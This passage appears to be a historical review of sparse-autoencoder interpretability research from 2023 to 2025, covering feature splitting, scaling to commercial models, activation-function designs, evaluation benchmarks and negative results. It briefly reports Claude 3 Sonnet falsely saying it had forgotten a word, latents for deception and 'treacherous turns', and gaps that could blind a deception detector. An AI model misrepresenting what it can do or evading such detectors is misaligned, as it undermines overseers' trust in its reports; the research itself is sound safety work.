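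To see how much the dictionary missed, the team replaced the model's MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The model kept 79% of the benefit it gets from the MLP layer. With a dictionary of 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned against reading too much into these percentages, since a model trained from scratch with a small MLP layer could reach similar ones.

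### The Arabic script latent

The paper examines a few latents in much more detail. One of them, A/1/3450, seems to respond to Arabic script, which is easy to check because Arabic characters have their own range of codes. The paper acknowledges that such examples were chosen because they are easy to test.

If the latent is specific, it should fire on Arabic script and little else. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5. The weak activations may mean that the latent's direction is slightly off, but they have little effect on the model's output.

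Sensitivity is the reverse, whether the latent fires whenever Arabic script is present, and A/1/3450 often doesn't. It doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent fires instead. When the tokeniser splits a character into two tokens, it usually fires only on the second. Across 40 million tokens, the correlation between its activation and a simple measure of Arabic script was 0.74.

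To test what the latent does, the team then subtracted its contribution from the MLP activations and ran the rest of the model. The model got worse at predicting Arabic characters and better at predicting a full stop in the same passage. They also gave the model the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10" and held the latent at its highest observed value, and the model produced Arabic script instead of more numbers. These tests are the best evidence that the latent is part of how the model works. The autoencoder learns only from activations, not from their effect on the output, so it could easily have found a pattern in the text that the model doesn't use.

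Nobody would have found this latent by examining single neurons. Its direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity matches it best responds to a mixture of other non-English languages. When the team trained a second transformer from a different random start, its autoencoder produced a very similar latent, with a correlation of 0.91. The median correlation between matching latents in the two dictionaries was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

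### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries split latents into more specific ones, an effect that Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their clearest example is base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 latents had one that responded to base64, the dictionary with 4,096 had three, and the dictionary with 16,384 had many more.

The team couldn't see at first why there should be three base64 latents. One responded mostly to letters and another to digits, and both predicted more base64. The digit latent gave less weight to a further digit, because the tokeniser joins neighbouring digits into one token and another digit rarely comes next. The third latent seemed to follow no rule until someone decoded the strings and found that they contained ordinary text, a distinction nobody had been looking for.

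Bricken and colleagues suggest that the model has a very large set of true features, many close together, and that a small dictionary merges neighbouring ones. On this view, a larger dictionary separates features more finely, and choosing exactly the right number of latents matters less. The divisions don't form a neat tree, because latents can merge as well as split as the dictionary grows.

A less flattering explanation is that the L1 penalty might favor latents for combinations, whether or not the model uses those combinations. One of the dictionaries has more than a hundred latents for "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics or physics. In the numerical example, A at 3 and B at 4 give the same result as C at 5, but their penalty is 7 instead of 5. Similarly, if "the" and physics often occur together, one latent for the pair incurs a smaller penalty than two separate latents.

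The team acknowledged this possibility but thought the model probably does represent some of these combinations. If it stored "the" and physics separately, it could only add a preference for words that follow "the" to a preference for physics words. A feature for the combination would let it predict the next word more precisely. This argument is reasonable, but the experiments don't settle it. In a later comment on Conjecture's report, Sharkey judged that the latents were probably too fine-grained to match what networks use. Feature absorption, a related fault in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs, became a concern in 2024.

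### Who came first, and whom others followed

Conjecture's report came out ten months before Anthropic's paper, and the independents' paper came out a few weeks before it. Bricken and colleagues wrote that Sharkey and his co-authors deserve credit for focusing on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was still treating them as one option among several. Bricken and colleagues also described the independents' project as a parallel investigation.

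The groups were in contact, though. Trenton Bricken had commented on a draft of the Conjecture report. Jermyn gave feedback on the independents' paper, and four of its five authors gave feedback on Anthropic's. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, posted three days after Anthropic's paper, one of the independents wrote that both teams had followed Conjecture's lead, but he didn't know how directly Conjecture's work had inspired Anthropic. Conjecture had started from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Anthropic posed the problem and listed the approach, and outsiders then picked out the version that worked.

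People nevertheless built on Anthropic's paper first. Neel Nanda replicated it on an open one-layer model and released weights, training code and a tutorial in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. He confirmed the main results but also found that more than half of his latents fired very rarely. Almost all of these had nearly the same encoder direction, which he couldn't interpret. His choice of paper is weaker evidence of its influence than it seems, because Anthropic had shown him preliminary results and invited his comments.

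Perhaps more tellingly, a reader who reviewed Conjecture's report on the forum confused the order of the papers, and Sharkey had to point out that neither the report nor the independents' paper could be a reproduction of Anthropic's work, which came later. Academic citations were fairer, as later papers often list all the early studies together. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) also published the independents' paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, while Anthropic put its paper on its own website.

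Anthropic's paper went deeper than the independents' and gave later researchers more to work with, which may help explain its greater influence, although nobody has shown that this is why they chose it. Anthropic had two dozen authors to the independents' five. Its paper tested individual latents in five ways, compared two separately trained models, and described feature splitting, which gave others a phenomenon to explain. It also reported latents that activate each other through the text the model writes. One fires on words in capitals and predicts an underscore, another fires on the underscore and predicts more capitals, and together they can produce names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE.

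The effect of the interactive presentation is harder to assess. Readers could browse every latent in 90 dictionaries, see the text that activated it, and judge for themselves whether the descriptions fitted. There is no direct evidence that this persuaded people, though it plausibly did.

Reputation very likely helped, though the evidence is anecdotal. *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, an undated blog post, says that Anthropic had been "teasing" the research for a year, so at least some people were waiting for it. Another blog post, *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and the number of young researchers he was mentoring. If so, Nanda, who was outside Anthropic, may have done as much to popularize the method as Anthropic's reputation did.

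Computing power affected the experiments. Anthropic used at least 160 times as many activation vectors as the independents, and reported that more data made the latents look sharper and easier to interpret. Each of the independents' training runs took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. But outsiders could still do this research in 2023. The model Anthropic studied was smaller than either of the independents' models, and Nanda replicated the core results by himself.

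Bricken and colleagues expected that to change. A dictionary a hundred times larger than an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons would have a million latents and around 20 billion parameters, and training it might cost more than training the original model. They wrote that much of mechanistic interpretability would now depend on solving a difficult engineering problem of a kind that frontier labs were good at. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to one of Anthropic's commercial models. Hoagy Cunningham, who had joined Anthropic by then, was a coauthor. A member of one of the outside teams observed in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that the autoencoder design was almost identical to what both groups had been using eight months earlier.

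## Sparse autoencoders at scale, 2024

By early 2024 sparse autoencoders had worked on small language models, but nobody had shown that they worked on a model the size of a commercial chatbot. That spring and summer, Anthropic and OpenAI published work applying the method to commercial models, while Google DeepMind changed the autoencoder's design and gave away a large collection of trained autoencoders. Outside researchers wrote much of the software and found many of the method's faults.

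### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, and did not disclose its exact size. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead latents | Live latents, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
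| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A latent counted as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only a little over four times as many live ones. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

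Many latents were more abstract than those in Anthropic's one-layer model. One fired on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not in an English sentence, and it fired on division by zero, invalid inputs and many other errors in code. Another latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the team had trained the autoencoders only on text.

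To measure how specific such latents were, the team had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four latents from 0 to 3. When a latent fired strongly, the text nearly always matched its description. Weak activations were less reliable, as they had been in 2023. The bridge latent, for instance, fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The team had more trouble measuring sensitivity and left this to future work.

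The latents were not simply copies of neurons. In a random sample, 82% of them had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

### Turning latents up and down

The team then fixed single latents at chosen values while the model ran. When they set the code-error latent to three times its highest observed value, the model made up an error message for a correct program. When they set it to minus five times that maximum, the model gave the output a faulty program would have produced without the bug. When they set the bridge latent to ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic kept a public demonstration, *Golden Gate Claude*, online for 24 hours.

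These experiments are good evidence about the latents' effects, because the researchers had interpreted each latent only from texts where it was active and then switched it on in texts where it was inactive. But they set the latents to values several times higher than any the model had produced by itself, so the experiments show what a latent can make the model do more clearly than what it does at ordinary strengths.

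Templeton and colleagues gave particular attention to latents that might matter for safety. One responded to insecure code, and turning it up made Claude write a program with a buffer overflow, a common security hole. Others responded to scam emails, biological weapons, flattery, secrecy and "treacherous turns", in which someone cooperates until they can gain by stopping. In one test, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said it had, although a transformer can't forget text that is still in its input. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When the researchers set this latent to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it.

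The team warned against reading much into this. A model trained on a great deal of human writing will have representations of lying and betrayal whether or not it tends to lie. They also wrote that they had not shown any of the latents to be useful for safety, only that many might be.

They made one small comparison with a simpler method. From the few example prompts they had used to find a latent, they subtracted the model's activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones and used the difference as a direction. They couldn't interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended. Having so few examples put the simpler method at a disadvantage. Comparisons on larger labelled datasets followed in 2025.

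### How much was missing

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. To find out which concepts get a latent, the team took 100 to 200 examples from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables) and looked up how often each name appears in text similar to the training data.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" reported that a dictionary had about an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly one mention per 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The reconstruction might still carry some information about a missing concept, since latents for "in New York state" and "large city that isn't a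 capital" together identify New York City.

Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a complete list of features, even for this one layer. With current methods, finding all the features in every layer would take far more computing power than training the model had. They also suspected that models spread many features across several layers, which an autoencoder trained on one layer can't fully untangle. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders of 2025 were a response to this problem.

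### Repairing the activation function

Anthropic's 2024 autoencoders still used an L1 penalty, so they still had the problem of shrinkage. Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey, who were outside the labs, had pointed out this problem earlier that year and proposed rescaling each latent after training.

At Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, argued that rescaling might not be enough, because the penalty can also distort the directions an autoencoder learns. They pointed out that an encoder has two jobs. It decides which latents are active, and it estimates how strong they are. Only the first needs a sparsity penalty, so they separated the two:

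f = 1[W_gate(x − b_d) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_d) + b_mag)

The first factor is a gate that equals one or zero for each latent, and the second is the latent's strength. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication latent by latent. A gate that jumps from zero to one provides no useful gradient for training, so the team applied the L1 penalty to the positive part of the sum inside the gate. An extra loss term penalized errors in reconstructing the input from those same sums, so that training would open the gate for latents that help with reconstruction.

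On models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as ordinary ones for similar reconstruction quality. Training them took up to 50% more compute, so the team gave the ordinary autoencoders 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. In a small blind study, human raters found the two kinds about equally interpretable.

OpenAI's Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, took a more direct route and dropped the penalty altogether. Following an idea from 2013, their TopK encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero:

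f = TopK(W_e(x − b_d))

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

Since k fixes the number of active latents in advance, researchers don't have to tune λ to get the right sparsity. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of active latents, however simple or complicated it is.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind replaced its gated design with a simpler one. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent a threshold θ of its own, below which its activation is zero and above which the value passes through unchanged. They also penalised L0 itself:

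JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The second term counts the active latents. For any single input, a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves this count unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Averaged over many inputs, however, the count changes smoothly, because a slightly higher threshold switches the latent off on the few inputs where it was only just active. The slope of the average loss with respect to the threshold of latent i is

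(E[I_i | z_i = θ_i] − λ) · p_i(θ_i)

Here p_i(θ_i) measures how often the latent's value falls right at its threshold, and I_i is the extra reconstruction error from switching it off there. Training lowers the threshold if that error exceeds λ and raises it otherwise. The team estimated the slope from inputs for which the latent's value fell within a narrow window around the threshold.

To see how the designs differ, suppose an encoder computes three values for each of two tokens, and any value below 1 is noise.

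| Activation function | First token: 5, 2, 0.6 | Second token: 5, 0.6, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5, 2, 0.6 | 5, 0.6, 0.4 |
| ReLU with biases lowered by 0.7 | 4.3, 1.3, 0 | 4.3, 0, 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 5, 2, 0 | 5, 0.6, 0 |
| JumpReLU with θ = 1 | 5, 2, 0 | 5, 0, 0 |

An ordinary ReLU either lets the noise through or removes it by weakening the real signals. TopK handles the first token correctly but has to keep one noisy value for the second.

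In tests on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed the activations better than gated ones at every level of sparsity, and as well as TopK ones or slightly better, but their latents were no more interpretable. Under 0.06% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,000 fired on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these tended to be harder to understand.

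Researchers outside the labs also worked on this subject. Glen Taggart had already proposed ProLU, which also sets values below a threshold to zero, but Gao and colleagues found that it gave less faithful reconstructions than TopK.

### A dictionary for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. They took the activations from the residual stream five sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of the latents were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary. In some of OpenAI's tests without measures to prevent this, up to 90% died. The team reduced the number of dead latents by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trained dead latents to predict what the live ones had failed to reconstruct.

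The project belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team. Its acknowledgements thank Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike for leading the team, and a colleague for supporting the work "after their departure".

The group fitted a formula for the reconstruction error, as a share of the variance, in terms of the number of latents n and the number active k:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

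The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on n at all. With 32 active latents and the published values of the constants, the formula becomes roughly

L(n) ≈ 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20

That gives an error of 0.36 with a million latents and 0.30 with 16 million. Even an unlimited dictionary would leave a fifth of the variance unexplained. The group had not expected this limit, and suggested that some of the activations might be noise or have a structure that sparse latents can't capture. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that the error falls more slowly for these models as the dictionary grows.

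A reconstruction error of 0.3 is hard to judge by itself, so Gao and colleagues put the reconstruction back into GPT-4 and measured how well the model still predicted text. Earlier papers had reported the share of the loss recovered:

1 − (loss with the reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

By this measure, the GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2%. But replacing the whole residual stream with zeros makes a model useless, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the original loss is 2 and zeros raise it to 12, a reconstruction that raises it to 2.18 scores 98.2%, even though an increase of 0.18 can mean a large loss of ability.

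The group therefore measured the quality of the reconstruction in terms of training compute. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. Anyone who studied GPT-4 only through these latents would in effect be studying a much weaker model. Gao and colleagues also conceded that many latents, especially in GPT-4, still fired on unrelated things.

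OpenAI released its code, a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and a website for browsing the latents of both GPT-2 small and GPT-4. Because GPT-4 itself remained private, outsiders could browse its latents but not experiment on them.

### Gemma Scope

In August 2024 Google DeepMind released a collection of sparse autoencoders that outsiders could use in full. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Gemma Scope* that the high cost of training a complete set was holding back research outside industry. Most work on modern models had covered only one layer, often in a model that nobody else could run.

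Gemma Scope contains JumpReLU autoencoders for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and at some layers of the 27B model. It includes more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity, and more than 30 million latents in total. Dictionaries range from about 16,000 latents to a million. Training took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk.

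Few universities could have produced Gemma Scope. Its license lets anyone use the weights, so a student could now test a hypothesis about any layer of a fairly capable model without training an autoencoder. The release also meant that many later studies examined the same models and the same autoencoder design. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes a 2025 successor, Gemma Scope 2, which covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Both releases also include transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, though the first had only one set, for Gemma 2 2B.

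### Tools and follow-up work outside the labs

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that Anthropic's results with sparse autoencoders "inspired a flurry of followup work". Templeton and colleagues also describe a flurry, listing 13 projects that followed the 2023 papers in less than eight months, most of them from outside the frontier labs. They selected these examples, so the list isn't a full count. They credit the excitement to both the independent researchers' paper and Anthropic's.

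Much of this work depended on tools built by outsiders. In early 2024, Joseph Bloom published autoencoders for every residual-stream layer of GPT-2 small, and his training code grew into SAELens, a library for training, loading and analysing autoencoders. In March he and Johnny Lin announced Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up a latent, read the texts that activate it and test it on new text. Google DeepMind hosted its interactive demo of Gemma Scope on Neuronpedia instead of building its own site.

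EleutherAI released a library for training TopK autoencoders that largely followed OpenAI's recipe, along with autoencoders for open models such as Llama 3 8B. It also worked on automatically explaining latents. To test a description of a latent, OpenAI's 2023 method asked a language model to predict the latent's strength on every token, which takes a lot of compute for millions of latents. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI instead gave a language model the description and asked simpler questions, such as whether the latent would fire somewhere in a passage or whether the highlighted words had activated it.

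New autoencoder designs also appeared every few months, and the labs shaped some of the outside ones quite directly by publishing lists of weaknesses in their own methods. Anthropic and OpenAI had both suggested dividing a dictionary among "experts" so that each input uses only part of it. Mudide and colleagues did this a few months later with Switch autoencoders. OpenAI had also said that a fixed number of latents per token was probably not ideal. BatchTopK, by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, instead keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so difficult tokens can have more latents than easy ones.

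### Circuits made of latents

Autoencoders offered a way back from circuits of attention heads to the circuits of features in the *Distill* articles.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) were the best-known group outside the AI labs to build circuits from autoencoder latents, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The group included Yonatan Belinkov, who had written the early survey of NLP methods. They trained autoencoders throughout Pythia-70M and used gradients to estimate how much each latent affected a chosen output, because switching off every latent in turn would have taken too many runs. They also kept each autoencoder's reconstruction error as a separate part of the circuit, so that the latents and errors added up to the model's real activations and the circuit included whatever the autoencoders had missed.

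One of their tasks was subject-verb agreement, the "dogs bark" problem from the 2018 workshop. They found some latents that detected whether the subject was singular or plural and others that made the matching verb form more likely.

In their second experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the biographies of professors from those of nurses, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier relied heavily on gender and was only about 62% accurate on balanced data. The researchers then read descriptions of the latents in its circuit and switched off the ones that seemed to be about gender. Accuracy rose to about 88%, without any balanced training data. Few others in this period used latents to fix a known problem, though here the model was very small and the researchers had planted the fault themselves.

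Templeton and colleagues tried something similar on a larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave it the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and looked for the latents that most favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany". The top five responded to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which roughly matches the expected chain of reasoning. These latents were hard to find by activation strength, and the Lakers latent ranked only 70th on that measure. The team admitted that the example was "somewhat cherry-picked" and that other prompts had shown no interesting intermediate steps.

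### Reconstruction error at a given L0

Researchers judged most new designs by how well the autoencoder reconstructed activations at a given L0, the average number of active latents. They compared designs at the same L0 because any autoencoder reconstructs its input better when it can use more latents. They usually plotted error against L0 and considered a design an improvement if its curve was lower throughout.

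Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but anyone can compute the two numbers in this score automatically and compare them across labs. The error is also somewhat important because whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild is a part of the model that its latents can't explain.

A good score doesn't guarantee useful latents. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely large dictionary with a latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active latent but explain nothing. At Anthropic, Templeton and colleagues had tried a different sparsity penalty that improved their usual measurements but made the latents harder to interpret, and they didn't know why.

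OpenAI therefore tried other measures. It took 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language, and checked whether any single latent was good at each. That test takes little compute, but it depends on people being able to guess which features a model has. OpenAI also tested whether short text patterns could predict when a latent fires. Earlier automated methods had scored broad descriptions too highly. The description "stop", for example, scored well for a unit that fired only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". In a third test, OpenAI switched off one latent at a time and measured how many possible next tokens this affected. Larger dictionaries generally did better on all these measures.

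Outsiders went further in December 2024, when Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released SAEBench, a suite of eight measures. Some test whether latents separate different concepts, or whether switching latents off can remove knowledge from a model. Across more than 200 autoencoders, they found that better reconstruction at a given L0 didn't reliably bring better results on the other measures. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) came to a similar conclusion by testing whether latents distinguish the meanings of words such as "bank".

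### Feature absorption

A flaw in a sparse autoencoder can sometimes improve its score. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied a property they knew for every token, its first letter. They trained linear probes to detect each letter and looked for latents that detected the same letters.

"A Is for Absorption" (2024) reported sparse autoencoder latents that seemed to mean "starts with S" and fired on most such words, but not on a few, such as "short". On those words a more specific latent fired instead, and it had absorbed the "starts with S" direction into its own.

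The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, g for "starts with S" and s for the word itself. There are two ways to rebuild it with a dictionary of two latents:

| Directions of the two latents | Active on "short" | Sum of activations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| g and s | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| g and g + s (scaled to length one) | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

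The second dictionary is sparser and just as accurate, so it has a lower loss under either penalty. The general latent only has to be inactive on "short", and its encoder can do this by subtracting the strength of s from the strength of g.

Absorption resembles the narrowness of the 2023 latents for "the" in physics texts, but it is harder to notice because an absorbed latent has gaps that its description doesn't reveal. A researcher who used one as a detector would miss some cases without warning, and a latent for deception might have the same kind of gap. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they examined, including many from Gemma Scope, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

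Matryoshka autoencoders were one attempted remedy. They contain nested dictionaries, and each smaller dictionary must reconstruct the input using only its own latents. A general latent in a small dictionary therefore can't leave gaps for specific latents that exist only in the larger ones. In SAEBench, these autoencoders were slightly worse at reconstruction for a given L0 but much better at separating concepts.

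Other tests with known answers were discouraging. In a 2024 forum post, Robert Aizi used an autoencoder to look for the board state in a transformer trained on Othello, where linear probes had been successful. The autoencoder had latents for only 9 of the 180 board features he was looking for.

### Errors, random seeds and random weights

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether the part of a model's activations that an autoencoder fails to rebuild is unimportant noise, as researchers often hoped. Using Bloom's autoencoders on GPT-2 small, he replaced the activations first with their reconstructions and then with random vectors equally far from the originals. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions two to four and a half times as much as the random vectors did, and shrinkage didn't explain the difference. A random error falls mostly along directions that the model hardly uses,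 so the autoencoder's errors must fall more often along directions that matter.

Engels, Riggs and Tegmark examined the reconstruction errors in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They could predict about half of the error vector from the original activation with a simple linear formula, which would be impossible if the error were random noise. Larger autoencoders also tended to fail on the same passages as smaller ones, which makes greater scale alone less likely to eliminate the errors.

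Another worry was that the latents depended on the random weights from which an autoencoder starts training. If the latents correspond to the features a model really uses, a different random start should produce much the same latents. Paulo and Belrose of EleutherAI trained autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights and matched up the latents with the most similar directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), they report that two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their latents. TopK autoencoders had better reconstruction scores than ones with an L1 penalty, but their latents overlapped less across random starts.

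The unshared latents may still be meaningful, because if a model has many more features than a dictionary has room for, two autoencoders could each find a different selection of real ones. But the mismatch undermines the idea that a dictionary is the definitive list of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose recommended treating a dictionary as one of several useful ways to divide up the activations.

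*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), first released under a different title, raised doubts about the latents' descriptions. It extended Anthropic's 2023 test with shuffled weights to Pythia models of several sizes. The researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers, trained autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model describe the latents and score the descriptions. The scores were about as high as those for the trained models.

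A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about language, but its activations still reflect which tokens are in the input. Text is sparse, since any given word is absent from most passages. An autoencoder trained on these activations can therefore find latents for single words, the kind that had scored well in Anthropic's test. The trained models' latents tended to be more abstract, but the average score didn't reflect this. So a high score needs to be compared with the score for the same model with random weights, a comparison most earlier papers lacked.

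## Negative results and Google DeepMind's change of priorities, early 2025

By the end of 2024, researchers had many ways to compare sparse autoencoders with one another, but they had rarely checked whether an autoencoder did a useful job better than a method that needed less compute. Between October 2024 and March 2025, four groups checked this on downstream tasks, which are tasks one can describe without mentioning interpretability. All four relied at least partly on Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind itself had released.

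### Removing knowledge

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models forget hazardous biology. They used WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. A model can get a quarter of these right by guessing, so they kept only the questions it answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options. For the older model, Gemma 2B, that left 172 questions.

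To find suitable latents, the researchers discarded any that fired too often on ordinary encyclopaedia text and ranked the rest by how often they fired on text about the hazardous topics. They then changed the chosen latents while the model ran. Switching a latent off did not work. With a latent for natural selection and adaptation set to zero, the model still answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats correctly with a probability above 0.99. The researchers had to set the latent far below zero, to a value the autoencoder never produces by itself. At about −18, the model gave a wrong answer with equally high probability.

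On Gemma 2 2B, Farrell and colleagues compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a model's weights to disrupt its activations on hazardous text while preserving them elsewhere. Both methods could lower the biology score by similar amounts. The autoencoder method did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as geography and US history, but raised the loss on web text less. The researchers concluded that either the autoencoders or the way of intervening would have to improve before the approach could compete. In March 2025, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* made a more favourable claim for the same general approach.

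### Steering and detecting 500 concepts

The broadest comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), came from Stanford in January 2025. It tested about a dozen methods on detecting whether a text contains a given concept and on steering a model to bring the concept into its answers. The tests covered two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, the researchers drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it.

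Each concept had 144 training examples. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, which expressed the concept, and the Gemma models' ordinary answers served as the negative ones. For the detection test, the team added harder negative examples that used a related word in a different sense.

One of the simplest rivals was the difference in means:

w = (average activation on positive examples) − (average activation on negative examples)

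A researcher can detect the concept by taking the dot product of w with a new activation, and steer the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations as it generates text. Anthropic had tried this in 2024 with only a few example prompts and had little success.

The team scored detection by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. For steering, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. For example, an answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 3/(1 + ½ + ½), or 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, as when a model talks about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignores the question.

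| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
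| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

ReFT-r1 learns a single direction from labelled examples for detection and steering together.

The low detection score of 0.695 is mostly due to bad descriptions. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and used the training examples to pick the best latent, the score rose to 0.917, so the dictionaries often did contain a good detector, but its description named something else. A classifier that only counted words did about as well, however. GPT-4o mini's texts evidently contained obvious clues, which makes the 0.917 less impressive.

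Choosing latents this way didn't help with steering. A latent that detects a concept well may do little to produce it, and the linear probe, though among the best detectors, steered even worse than the autoencoders. The difference in means did modestly better than the autoencoders, winning 58.7% of steering comparisons. The most damaging result was that prompting the model to mention a concept worked several times better than editing its activations, which counted against nearly every activation steering method, including autoencoders.

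Wu and colleagues acknowledged that Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions tend to name particular words and miss abstract ideas, and that better descriptions might improve the autoencoders' results. They also pointed out that supervised methods need someone to name the concept first.

### Probing in difficult conditions

A month later, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a group at MIT led by Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels looked for conditions under which autoencoders should have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe has so many weights that, with little or poor data, it can easily learn chance patterns in the training examples. A probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less prone to this. The group tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. Most of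 their results are for Gemma 2 9B, and they repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

For each task, the researchers ranked the latents by how much their average activation differed between the two classes, then trained a classifier on the top 16 or 128. For comparison, they applied five standard methods, including logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe), to the raw activations.

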